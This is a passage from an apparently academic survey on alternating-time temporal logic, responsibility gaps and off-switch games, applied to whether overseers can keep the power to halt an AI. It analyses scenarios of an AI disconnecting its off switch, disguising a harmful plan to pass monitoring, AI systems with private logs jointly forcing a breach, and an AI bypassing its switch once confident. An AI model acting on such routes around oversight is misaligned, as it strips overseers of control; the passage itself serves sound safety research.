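$$Y_0 = \{q : \varphi \text{ is true at } q\}, \qquad Y_{n+1} = Y_n \cap \{q : Y_n \in E_q(C)\}.$$

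Each pass uses only one-round lists. The set that remains is a fixed point, meaning that another pass would leave it unchanged. It is the greatest fixed point because we removed only states that no fixed point can contain. From any state in this set, $C$ can choose so that the next state is also in the set, and can do this forever. From a removed state, the other agents can answer every choice by $C$ with a reply that leads to a state removed earlier or to one where $\varphi$ is false. They can therefore make $\varphi$ false within finitely many rounds.

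This also explains why memory does not help, since the coalition needs only one good choice for each surviving state, however the coalition reached it. The calculation for "eventually" adds states instead of removing them. It starts with the states where $\varphi$ is true and repeatedly adds every state from which $C$ can force the next state into the set.

Model checking means deciding whether a formula is true in a given model. For ATL, model-checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and formula if every agent can see the current state. A richer language, $\text{ATL}^*$, lets a coalition pursue any combination of temporal goals with one strategy, but the worst-case time then grows doubly exponentially. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) lists these results and presents a tool for $\text{ATL}^*$. For finite histories, the tool combines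 the model with an automaton that tracks progress toward the goal, then removes unsafe states as above.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow, because the model may be huge. Ten agents with four actions each have over a million combinations of actions at every state. The tool therefore stores states and transitions in compressed form, which was much faster in tests than listing them one by one.

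### Letting the AI work without losing the switch

The overseer's ability to preserve the power to stop the AI seems easy to write in ATL:

$$\langle\!\langle \text{overseer} \rangle\!\rangle G\, \langle\!\langle \text{overseer} \rangle\!\rangle X\, \text{off}.$$

The inner part is true at $s_0$ and at "off", since a system that is off stays off. The calculation starts with these two states and removes neither, because halting leads from $s_0$ to "off". The whole formula is therefore true at $s_0$. This result is disappointing because the overseer can preserve the power to stop the AI by stopping it immediately.

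If the overseer lets the AI continue, the next state may be $s_1$. The overseer can let the AI work or ensure that it never loses the switch, but not both.

Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, shows that agents who can achieve each of two aims may have no single strategy that achieves both. In one example, two robots deliver pallets from two loading bays, which supply different production lines. A delivery adds 4 to the score of its line, and a delay takes 1 from both. The robots can guarantee either line a long-run average of 1 per step by serving only its bay, even if other traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can. But no joint strategy guarantees both lines an average above one third.

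A definition of lasting corrigibility should therefore require a single plan. The following one is a construction, not an established term. A state is lastingly corrigible if there is a strategy for each agent such that

- the overseers' strategies ensure, whatever the AI does, that they can always force "off" at the next step; and
- if the AI follows its strategy too, the system keeps running.

Enqvist and Goranko's logic has an operator for conditions of this kind. It assigns a goal to every coalition and is true when there is a single set of strategies in which each coalition's part guarantees that coalition's goal, whatever everyone else does. They call the idea behind it group protection, meaning that agents cooperate while protecting their private goals.

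State $s_0$ fails this test. We can make it pass by adding a warning state $w$ between $s_0$ and $s_1$. The AI then has to choose "disconnect" twice in a row, and halting still works in $w$.

| State | AI's choice | Overseer allows | Overseer halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | work | $s_0$ | off |
| $s_0$ | disconnect | $w$ | off |
| $w$ | work | $s_0$ | off |
| $w$ | disconnect | $s_1$ | off |

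The overseer can now allow the AI to go on in $s_0$ and halt it in $w$. If the AI always works, it runs forever. If it starts to disconnect the switch, the system moves to $w$ and then to "off", so it never reaches $s_1$. The overseer has to be able to see that the system is in $w$, and has only one round to react. If the overseer needs more time, there must be a longer series of warnings.

The overseer must also be prepared to use the switch. Suppose we want a strategy that keeps the AI both running and stoppable forever, whatever it does. The calculation starts with $s_0$ and $w$. The first pass removes $w$, because allowing may lead to $s_1$ and halting leads to "off". The second removes $s_0$, because allowing may lead to $w$ and halting leads to "off". No states remain, so an overseer who will never halt the AI cannot be sure of keeping the ability to halt it.

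State $w$ is not itself lastingly corrigible. The overseer has to halt there even if the AI would have gone back to work, so a false alarm causes an unnecessary shutdown.

Three designs show how lasting corrigibility compares with the one-step version, in which the overseers can guarantee either "off" or "on" at the next step, as they choose. All answers are for $s_0$.

| | AI cannot disconnect | Disconnection after a warning | Disconnection without warning |
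|---|---|---|---|
| One-step corrigible | yes | yes | yes |
| Lastingly corrigible | yes | yes | no |
| Overseer can always halt, whatever anyone did before | yes | no | no |

The last row, $\langle\!\langle \emptyset \rangle\!\rangle G\, \langle\!\langle \text{overseer} \rangle\!\rangle X\, \text{off}$, is the strongest guarantee because it holds even if the overseer is careless. Lasting corrigibility depends on the overseer's vigilance but not on the AI's good behavior.

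Unlike the one-step version, lasting corrigibility does not require that the overseers can guarantee the system stays on, so an AI that can turn itself off can still satisfy it.

An ATL formula is enough to tell the two designs with disconnection apart:

$$\langle\!\langle \text{overseer} \rangle\!\rangle X\,(\text{on} \wedge \langle\!\langle \text{overseer} \rangle\!\rangle G\, \langle\!\langle \text{overseer} \rangle\!\rangle X\, \text{off}).$$

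It means the overseer can keep the system on for one more round and still be able to preserve the switch afterward. It is true at $s_0$ with the warning state and false without that state.

A formula can also include the repair. Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues extend ATL with operators that add a state, change what is true at a state, or redirect a transition. Inserting $w$ takes one new state and five redirected transitions. A designer can thus write "after these changes, the overseer can preserve the switch" as one formula and check it, still in polynomial time.

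### What a single list leaves out

We can rewrite any long game as a single round in which each agent picks a complete strategy at the start and the outcome is the resulting history. Suppose we record only whether the AI runs forever with a working switch ("working"), ends up disconnected, or ends up off. The lists for the two designs with disconnection are as follows.

| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force, with or without a warning |
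|---|---|
| AI | {working, off}, {disconnected, off} |
| Overseer | {off}, {working, disconnected} |
| Both | {working}, {disconnected}, {off} |

The warning makes no difference to these lists, because halting at once guarantees "working or off" just as halting only after a warning does. Apart from the names of the outcomes, the lists are also the same as those for the original working switch, which the AI could not disconnect. The compressed lists therefore don't show that the AI can disable the switch without the overseer's help once the overseer has chosen to allow it.

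Actual powers, the exact sets that particular choices leave open, do reveal the difference. With the warning, the overseer has a strategy that leaves open exactly "working" and "off", whereas without it, any strategy that leaves "working" open also leaves "disconnected" open.

The compressed list also doesn't show when a power exists. It contains $\{\text{off}\}$ because the overseer can halt the AI at the start, but the overseer no longer has that power in $s_1$. Goranko and Jamroga's state effectivity models avoid this problem by giving every state its own lists. Three kinds of list cover what a coalition can ensure next, always, and until some event. Repeated calculation from the first kind gives the other two, as above.

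These lists still do not cover all of $\text{ATL}^*$, which can express an unlimited number of other patterns, such as "infinitely often". Goranko and Jamroga therefore also define path effectivity models, in which the outcomes are whole histories. One list for each coalition then covers every temporal pattern. For example, with the warning state, the overseer can force the set of histories in which the AI either works forever or is off immediately after its first warning. Without the warning state, this set contains only histories in which the AI works forever, and the overseer cannot force that. Goranko and Jamroga prove representation theorems for both kinds of model, extending the corrected version of Pauly's theorem to long games.

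The order of moves within a round is harder to recover. Suppose there is no warning state, but the overseer sees the AI's choice in $s_0$ before deciding. The overseer can then adopt the policy of halting the AI only if it tries to disconnect the switch, so $s_0$ is lastingly corrigible after all. But, as with the original switch, seeing the AI's choice adds nothing to the overseer's one-round list of guarantees. A warning state has the same benefit as letting the overseer move second, and it also appears in the lists.

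A list of what strategies can achieve also doesn't show whether an agent may abandon one strategy for another. In ATL, an agent always may. In the formula for preserving the switch, the outer operator refers to a strategy that the overseer follows, and the inner one allows the overseer to drop that strategy at any moment and halt the AI. Suppose instead that the overseer hands the strategy "allow in $s_0$, halt in $w$" to an automatic monitor that nobody can override. The monitor still prevents disconnection, but the overseer can no longer halt the AI in $s_0$ for some other reason. Some versions of ATL have irrevocable strategies to model commitments like this.

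### Outcomes that nobody could have prevented

If a system ends up in a bad state, people will want to know who could have prevented it. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, call an agent responsible for an outcome if at some point the agent had a strategy to prevent it. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's discussion of the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no single agent is responsible.

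Under this definition, both parties are responsible if the AI disconnects its switch, because the AI could have kept working and the overseer could have halted it. This holds even if the overseer had no warning, which seems harsh, because the overseer could then have prevented the disconnection only by halting an AI that had done nothing wrong.

Naumov and Tao's main example of a gap is the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. The President must authorize a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented the launch. If the President does not authorize a launch, nobody is responsible for the missiles not launching. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, since either officer might have refused, and neither officer could have guaranteed one.

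An off switch that needs two overseers' keys has the same problem. It passed the one-step tests, but if neither overseer turns a key and the AI stays on, neither could have stopped it alone. The AI may have been able to prevent the harm, but it is doubtful whether an AI can bear responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025) suggest in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that for now its responsibility should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers.

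Naumov and Tao study procedures with a yes-or-no result when everyone can see what has happened so far. They prove that such a procedure has no gaps exactly when every possible course of events includes a moment at which some agent has full control over the result. They call a procedure that meets this condition an elected dictatorship, because different agents may have this control on different courses of events.

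One direction of the proof is short. Whoever had full control could have forced the opposite result, and so is responsible for the actual one, even if they gave the decision away. In the paper's example, a dean may decide a matter or pass it to a committee of three, which takes a majority vote. No committee member can settle the vote alone, but the dean could have decided either way and remains responsible for whatever the committee does. Likewise, an overseer who has full control over shutdown and hands the decision to a committee remains responsible for the result.

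The theorem counts a gap whether the result is good or bad. Jiang and Naumov consider only violations of some rule, which makes gaps easier to avoid. In an example from Joseph Halpern, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Each factory could have saved the fish, so there is no gap when they die, although neither factory could have forced their death alone. The responsibility is then diffuse, meaning that several agents are responsible and each can blame the others. Disconnecting the switch likewise takes both the AI's action and the overseer's permission.

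*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that any procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents it must be a plain dictatorship.

Having people act in turn, with each seeing the earlier choices, can help make one person responsible for a failure. In Jiang and Naumov's example, a dance team consists of Ann, Bob and Charles, and the rules require a woman and a man in costumes of the same color. If they choose from three colors independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so a failure leaves a gap, with nobody responsible. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible, which avoids both the gap and the shared responsibility.

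Taking turns does not always work. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first, it cannot guarantee clemency, because the governor might refuse, and the governor cannot overrule the board if it refuses. The same is true, with the roles swapped, if the governor decides first. The two-key off switch has the same structure, so having the overseers turn their keys one after the other does not close its gap.

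Jiang and Naumov also determine how hard it is to check a procedure in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a compact logical formula describes the rule. An agent could have prevented a violation if it had a choice that works for all later choices by others. Ruling out gaps means showing that for every violation there is such an agent. This gives the pattern "for every, there is, for every", called $\Pi_3$. Ruling out diffusion has the pattern "for every, there is", called $\Pi_2$. Jiang and Naumov prove that each problem is as hard as any with its pattern, so a fast general method is unlikely. Ruling out both faults together is only $\Pi_2$-complete, and so apparently easier than ruling out gaps alone.

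When a gap remains, we can ask whether anyone could have prevented the gap itself. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) introduces this second-order responsibility and defines higher orders the same way, so third-order responsibility is responsibility for a second-order gap. It finds that in any game of the kind it studies, the gaps disappear at a high enough order. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) recommends this approach over blaming a whole group because it still identifies individuals.

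For the two-key switch, this is a reason to have the overseers act in turn after all. If the first overseer turns the key, the second alone decides whether the AI stops, and is responsible if it does not. A first overseer who refuses to turn the key is therefore responsible for leaving nobody responsible for the AI staying on. If the overseers act at the same time, neither can prevent this gap in responsibility alone, because each has to rely on the other.

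## Theorems on forcing with incomplete information

The warning state $w$ protects the off switch only if the overseer can see it. Suppose the overseer's screen shows "running" in $s_0$, in $w$, and in $s_1$, where the AI has already disconnected the switch. The plan "allow in $s_0$, halt in $w$" would still preserve the switch, but the overseer cannot carry it out because it requires different choices in states that look the same. Ordinary ATL still counts this plan as a strategy for the overseer, since its strategies may depend on things the agent cannot see.

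### Strategies an agent can follow

Logicians deal with this by restricting which strategies count. Write $q \sim q'$ if an agent cannot tell state $q$ from state $q'$. A strategy $\sigma$ is uniform if it prescribes the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. For a memoryless strategy, this means

$$\sigma(q) = \sigma(q') \quad \text{whenever} \quad q \sim q'.$$

For a strategy with perfect recall, the condition applies to histories instead of states. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, treat two histories as alike for an agent if they have the same length and the agent cannot tell them apart at any step.

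With the uninformative screen, the overseer has only two memoryless uniform strategies: keep allowing or halt immediately. If the overseer keeps allowing, the AI may disconnect the switch, and if the overseer halts immediately, no work gets done. With perfect recall, the overseer can also allow one round and then halt. This gets one round of work from the AI and is safe because the AI needs two rounds to disconnect the switch. Memory did not help a coalition keep something true when every agent could see the current state, but here even counting the rounds helps.

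### A repair that needs one bit

Suppose a system has a flaw in part 1 or part 2. Only the AI can see which part is faulty, only the overseer can install a patch, and there is time for one patch.

| | Overseer patches part 1 | Overseer patches part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in part 1 | repaired | still faulty |
| Flaw in part 2 | still faulty | repaired |

Wherever the flaw is, some patch works, so ordinary ATL counts the overseer as able to force a repair. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) describes this kind of ability as what agents might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

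A uniform strategy can still succeed by luck. "Patch part 1" is uniform, and it works if the flaw is in part 1. An agent has objective ability if some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state, so the overseer has objective ability wherever the flaw is. Subjective ability requires one uniform strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. The overseer lacks subjective ability because each patch fails in one of the two cases.

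The overseer therefore knows that a successful strategy exists without knowing which one it is. If $q$ is the actual state, the two kinds of knowledge differ in the order of the quantifiers:

$$\text{knowing that: for every } q' \sim q \text{ there is a } \sigma \text{ that succeeds from } q',$$

$$\text{knowing which: there is a } \sigma \text{ that succeeds from every } q' \sim q.$$

Beta and alpha effectivity differ in the same way, with the other players' choices in place of the possible states.

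Adding the AI to the coalition does not help if the AI cannot communicate. A joint strategy gives each member a uniform strategy of their own, so the overseer must still act only on what they can see. The AI's knowledge does not help because none of its actions affect the patch.

Now suppose the AI can send one bit before the overseer acts. If it truthfully names the faulty part and the overseer patches it, the repair always succeeds, so the pair can force a repair although neither can alone. The patches and their effects are the same as before, so the claim "the AI and the overseer can jointly force a repair" is ambiguous unless we specify what they can tell each other.

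The AI and the overseer must also interpret the bit the same way. The AI can use any of four rules to turn the flaw's location into a signal, and the overseer can use any of four to turn the signal into a patch. Two of the sixteen combinations always work. In one, the AI names the faulty part and the overseer patches that part. In the other, the AI names the sound part and the overseer patches the other part. If one party uses the first code and the other uses the second, the overseer always patches the wrong part. A claim that a coalition can force an outcome assumes that its members have agreed on a plan.

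An AI can stop the overseer from guaranteeing a repair by staying silent, but it cannot rule the repair out, because the overseer may still guess correctly. Both parties have full inability over "repaired", but only the AI can turn the overseer's guess into a certainty. The dummy test from the single-decision case detects this dependence because adding the AI to the overseer's coalition changes what the coalition can force.

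One way the overseer can get around the veto is to patch part 1 and then part 2, if there is time for a second patch. This requires memory if the screen looks the same after a failed patch, since a memoryless overseer would install the same patch again.

The other way is to punish silence, as in a voting example by Jamroga and colleagues. After voting, a voter can either show a coercer proof of the vote or refuse. If the coercer punishes everyone who does not prove that they voted as instructed, each voter must either obey or be punished. The coercer does not need to know how the voters who refused to show proof voted. An overseer could likewise halt the AI unless it names the faulty part. If the AI can stay silent but cannot lie, the outcome is either a repair or a shutdown. Whether the AI would choose to speak depends on its preferences, which partially observable off-switch games include.

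### When a new member takes away a guarantee

For subjective ability, Jamroga and colleagues require a coalition's strategy to succeed from every state that at least one member considers possible, so adding a member can remove an ability. Suppose a flaw is in either part 1 or part 2 of a system. The AI can patch part 1 itself, nobody can patch part 2, and the AI sees that the flaw is in part 1. Alone, it can force a repair. If the overseer joins but cannot rule out a flaw in part 2, the strategy must succeed in that case too. No strategy does, so the pair cannot force a repair.

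This violates the rule that a coalition never loses power by gaining members. Superadditivity therefore fails too, and Pauly's theorem does not apply to lists of subjective abilities. A group of AI systems could also pass a test of subjective ability even though one member could cause the harm alone, so an inspector looking for dangerous coalitions should use objective ability instead. Subjective ability is better suited to checking a single overseer's emergency plan, because a plan is of little use if the overseer does not know it will work.

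### Monitoring and basic powers

If the overseer of the original off switch sees the AI's choice before acting, the overseer gains the actual powers $\{r,o\}$ and $\{d,o\}$ but no new guarantees. Selective halting therefore does not appear in the list of guarantees.

van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist (2017), in *A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic*, introduced basic powers, which are the same as actual powers, because of an example with this structure. Alice can go left, which leads to outcome 1, or right, which lets Bob decide between outcomes 2 and 3. In a second version, Bob chooses first and Alice responds. Alice has the same guarantees in both, but only in the second can she leave exactly outcomes 1 and 2 open. If Alice is the overseer and going left means halting, this is the off switch without and with monitoring.

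The theorems concern extensive games, which are trees of successive moves. A partition groups the positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, and a strategy must choose the same move at every position in a group. Better monitoring splits the groups, which gives the overseer more strategies and can add basic powers.

Basic powers can therefore describe the quality of monitoring. Suppose the AI has a third choice, a disguised plan that leads to $d$ but looks like a revision.

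| What the overseer sees before deciding | Overseer's basic powers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $\{o\}$, $\{d,r\}$ |
| The AI's apparent choice | $\{o\}$, $\{d,r\}$, $\{d,o\}$, $\{d,r,o\}$ |
| The AI's real choice | $\{o\}$, $\{d,r\}$, $\{d,o\}$, $\{d,r,o\}$, $\{r,o\}$ |

The guarantees are the same in all three rows. Only an overseer who sees through the disguise has the basic power $\{r,o\}$, so only that overseer can stop every version of the plan while letting a real revision through. An overseer who trusts appearances can halt whenever the AI openly acts on the plan, but $d$ remains possible because the disguised plan still gets through.

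van Benthem and colleagues prove that two lists of sets are the basic powers of the players in some two-player game, possibly with hidden information, exactly when three conditions hold:

- Each player has at least one basic power.
- Every outcome in one player's basic power also belongs to some basic power of the other player.
- Every basic power of one player has an outcome in common with every basic power of the other.

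Van Benthem and colleagues also state which lists of ordinary guarantees can come from a game without hidden information. Such a list must satisfy determinacy, which means that for every set of outcomes, one player can force the outcome into the set or the other can force it out. The repair example fails this condition if we treat the location of the flaw as an opponent's move. The overseer cannot force a repair and the opponent cannot force a failure, so the list of guarantees alone shows that someone lacks information. The off-switch example meets the condition, so its list fits both a fully informed overseer and an uninformed one. For basic powers, van Benthem and colleagues had found no complete set of conditions for games without hidden information.

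Basic powers are also harder to combine over time. Suppose an overseer chooses between "on" and "off", and so has the basic powers $\{\text{on}\}$ and $\{\text{off}\}$. If the AI first shows a red or a green light that has no other effect, the overseer gains the strategy "off if red, on if green", which adds the basic power $\{\text{on}, \text{off}\}$. A meaningless signal can therefore create a new basic power, and an overseer who used that power would be letting the AI decide.

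For similar reasons, two games can have the same basic powers at every stage but different ones when the players play the stages in sequence. So we cannot calculate the basic powers of a long game from those of its stages, although we could do this for guarantees when the players saw everything. Van Benthem and colleagues solve this by allowing strategies that leave several moves open at one position. The overseer then has $\{\text{on}, \text{off}\}$ from the start, so the light adds nothing, and the basic powers of a sequence depend only on those of its stages. The two versions of Alice and Bob's game still have different basic powers.

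### What a general algorithm can decide

When agents see everything, an algorithm can work backward from a goal and choose a good action for each state separately. This method can fail when agents have incomplete information, because a uniform strategy must choose the same action in states that look the same to the agent. In the repair example, the method picks "patch part 1" in one state and "patch part 2" in the other, although the agent cannot tell the two states apart.

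For memoryless strategies, the problem can still be solved exactly. Galimullin and colleagues describe an algorithm that guesses a uniform strategy, deletes every transition the strategy would never use, and checks whether all the remaining paths reach the goal. A finite model has finitely many memoryless strategies, so a computer can always find the answer, but there may be far too many strategies to try one by one. Jamroga and colleagues note that with full information, checking takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. With uniform memoryless strategies, the problem is $\Delta_2^P$-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could also consult a solver for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

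These results assume a complete list of the system's states. Engineers usually describe a system by its variables instead, and thirty yes-or-no variables give over a billion states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) determines how hard the problem is for such compact descriptions and corrects an earlier result.

| Question about uniform memoryless strategies | All states listed | Compact description |
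|---|---|---|
| One step, objective ability | P | PSPACE |
| One step, subjective ability | between NP and $\Delta_2^P$ | $P^{NEXP}$ |
| ATL, objective or subjective ability | $\Delta_2^P$ | $P^{NEXP}$ |

P means polynomial time and PSPACE means polynomial memory. $P^{NEXP}$ is like $\Delta_2^P$, except that the solver handles problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. With a compact description, deciding whether the overseer has an action they know will work is therefore as hard in the worst case as any question in ATL, even though the decision covers only one step.

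When agents have incomplete information and perfect recall, no algorithm can determine for every game whether a group of agents can force a given outcome. Dima and Ţiplea prove this using Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. For each machine, they construct a game with three agents in which agents 1 and 2 can keep the system out of an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could determine for every such game whether agents 1 and 2 can do this could also determine for every Turing machine whether it halts, which no algorithm can do.

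In this construction, agents 1 and 2 each see very little, while agent 3 sees everything and decides how the history branches. The possible histories of a given length, placed side by side, encode the contents of the machine's tape. Agent 1 cannot tell some histories from a neighbor on one side, and agent 2 cannot tell them from a neighbor on the other. Each agent must act the same way in histories it cannot tell apart, so its action in one history carries over to the next, which lets the game copy the machine's movement along its tape. To avoid the error state, the agents must simulate the machine correctly at every step.

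The strategies in the proof are easy to compute, so the difficulty comes from the agents' different views. The proof covers both the version in which a strategy must work from the actual state and the version in which the agents must know that it works.

Undecidability rules out a method that is right about every system, but an inspector may still be able to settle a particular case. It also affects yes and no answers differently, depending on the goal. Suppose two AI systems with separate logs want to cause a breach. If they have a joint strategy that guarantees one, it must succeed within some fixed number of rounds, because each round has finitely many possible results. A search through longer and longer strategies will eventually find it. If they have no such strategy, the search may run forever without confirming this. No other general method can confirm it in every case, because the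 problem is also undecidable for goals of reaching some state, as Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) report in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*.

The reverse is true if the two systems want to keep a hidden process running forever. If they cannot, there is some number of rounds within which every joint strategy fails, and a search will eventually reach that number. If they can, the search may never end. Unfortunately, a safety inspector often wants to certify that no breach can be forced, which such a search cannot confirm.

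The construction depends on a team whose members see different things. Berthon and colleagues show that an algorithm exists if the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below. An algorithm still exists if the ranking changes during play, or if there is no ranking for a limited time. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) relies on the same condition to solve its games, which are constructed so that a ranking always exists. Earlier work covered coalitions whose members all have the same information, which includes coalitions that share everything they see and any AI acting alone.

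An AI that sees everything its overseer sees, and also its own internal logs, ranks above the overseer in information, so an algorithm can determine what the pair can force. Two AI systems with private logs have no such ranking. Sharing their logs might let them do more together, and would also make it possible to determine what they could do. Even when an algorithm exists, the easiest versions of the problem with perfect recall take exponential time in the worst case.

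### Certifying that an AI cannot force something

Wang leaves inability under imperfect information for future work, but the results above already show that it is not safe to assume an AI has no memory. Suppose one of two ports is open, they look the same from inside the system, and a failed attempt leaves no trace. A memoryless AI would keep trying the same port, even if it was the closed one, but an AI that keeps notes would try one and then the other. A proof that no memoryless strategy forces a breach therefore does not rule out that a system that stores its past actions could force one. An inspector can handle a limited memory by including its contents in the description of each state, which makes the model larger but keeps the problem decidable.

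It is safe to assume that the AI sees everything, because if an all-seeing AI has no strategy that forces a breach, neither does an AI that sees less, with or without memory. The same argument covers a team of AI systems with different logs, so a fast check that assumes full information can sometimes settle cases for which no general exact method exists.

The drawback is false alarms. An effectivity function contains no probabilities, so an AI counts as able to get through whether it would have to guess one of two ports or a long random password. Counting the first case seems a sensible precaution because the AI might guess correctly, but its chance of guessing the password is negligible.

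To assess the overseer's abilities safely, we need the opposite kind of test, one that may miss some strategies but never credits the overseer with one that does not work. Jamroga and colleagues show that simply applying the backward calculation to uniform actions does not provide such a test, because in some models it finds an ability that the agent lacks. In others it misses one that the agent has. Their corrected version groups all the states that the agents might confuse, including indirectly, as when one agent cannot rule out that another considers a state possible. It then requires one short-term strategy that works throughout the group.

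This gives a lower estimate of ability, and assuming that agents see everything gives an upper one. If the two estimates agree, their answer is correct. In tests with the voting example, they agreed every time, including on a model with 50,625 states. For the question of whether the coercer can make a voter obey or suffer, exact checking took roughly 2,500 times as long with 225 states as with 15, and it timed out at 3,375. The method is weak when states do not record what the agents have already done, so Jamroga and colleagues could not use it on two standard test problems. They argue, however, that real agents rarely forget their own recent actions.

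*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) applies such estimates when statements can have more than two truth values, and the two estimates again always agreed in its experiments. The tool described in *STV+Reductions* (2023) combines this approach with a search that discards inferior strategies. It can also shrink a model before checking it and test whether two models are equivalent for a given coalition.

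Another approach tracks what a single controller could believe. In the repair example, the overseer starts with two possibilities, and if patching part 1 fails, only a flaw in part 2 remains. Once the belief is part of the state, the controller needs no other memory. But twenty possible states allow over a million beliefs, and a system with infinitely many states can have infinitely many. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) therefore avoids listing beliefs. Its algorithm first works out what the controller should remember and then looks for a strategy that uses this memory.

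Language models can also help with the search. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose strategies, which a conventional program then checks. These are "natural" strategies, which are short ordered lists of rules such as "if the alarm is on, halt". An agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with their permitted length, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the system reached 92 percent accuracy on 4,211 problems that the researchers assembled. It handled up to 50 states and coalitions of 11 agents.

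The checking program accepts only strategies that it can prove successful, so a language model's mistake cannot produce a false certificate. This guarantee is useful for finding an overseer's shutdown plan, especially because a person could follow a short list of rules. It is less useful for showing that an AI has no escape strategy, since the language model may have failed to find one. Aruta and colleagues also place no limits on what agents can see, so a rule might depend on a fact that the overseer cannot check. For an overseer with an uninformative screen, one could allow only conditions about what the screen shows, which would make every proposed strategy uniform.

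## Game models of shutdown: ability and incentive

We have to add preferences to the game form to predict whether an AI system would escape shutdown or its overseer would halt it, because proving that either can act does not establish that it will. Most of the off-switch games that researchers have built concern an AI that shares its overseer's goals but lacks some information about those goals or about the world.

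### An AI with a reason to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models an AI with a plan that is worth $U$ to its overseer. The overseer knows $U$, which may be negative, while the AI has only a probability for each possible value. The AI can bypass its off switch and carry out the plan at once, announce the plan and wait for the overseer's decision, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0, and both parties receive the same payoff.

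| | Overseer allows | Overseer halts |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | $U$ | $U$ |
| AI waits | $U$ | 0 |
| AI switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The AI has full control over "off" because its first choice guarantees that the plan goes ahead and its third guarantees that it does not. The overseer therefore has full inability, and the design is not one-step corrigible. This is the same game form as the warehouse gate, with the AI in place of the robot that can open the gate, close it or delegate.

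Even so, the AI may do best by letting the overseer decide. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the AI waits, a rational overseer allows the plan only when it is good, so the average is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait by the difference $\Delta$ between waiting and the better of the other two choices. With a rational overseer,

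$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\}.$$

In the example, the AI's gain from waiting is the smaller of 6 and 4. This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The AI gains because the overseer's decision depends on $U$. If the switch were triggered only by lightning, which was equally likely to strike whatever the plan was worth, the AI would have no reason to wait.

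The incentive weakens if the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting then yields $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 40 percent. If the AI is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, it waits only if $e$ is below 5 percent. In this example, the AI defers exactly when the overseer's decision is less likely to be wrong than the AI's decision to act. An AI that is certain of $U$ has no reason to defer to an overseer who might make a mistake.

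Real overseers probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a parameter $\beta$ that is 0 for a perfectly rational overseer and grows as decisions become more random. For an AI whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that waiting is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

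$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An AI therefore stops deferring as it becomes more confident or trusts its overseer's judgment less. Sometimes it should stop deferring, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

Designers might try to get the AI to defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this makes the AI less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The model also assumes that the AI can learn about $U$ only from the overseer's decision. An AI with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

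An AI that can disable its switch may never do so, but its effectivity function is the same whether it is 60 or 95 percent sure, and however competent its overseer is. An overseer who relies on the AI's deference has to know what the AI believes. If the designers remove the option of acting without permission, "halt" always leads to "off", and the overseer no longer needs to know what the AI believes.

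### When the AI knows something the overseer does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the overseer knows everything relevant. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained code to do this. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Both parties get 0 if the code is not run and the following payoffs if it is.

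| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

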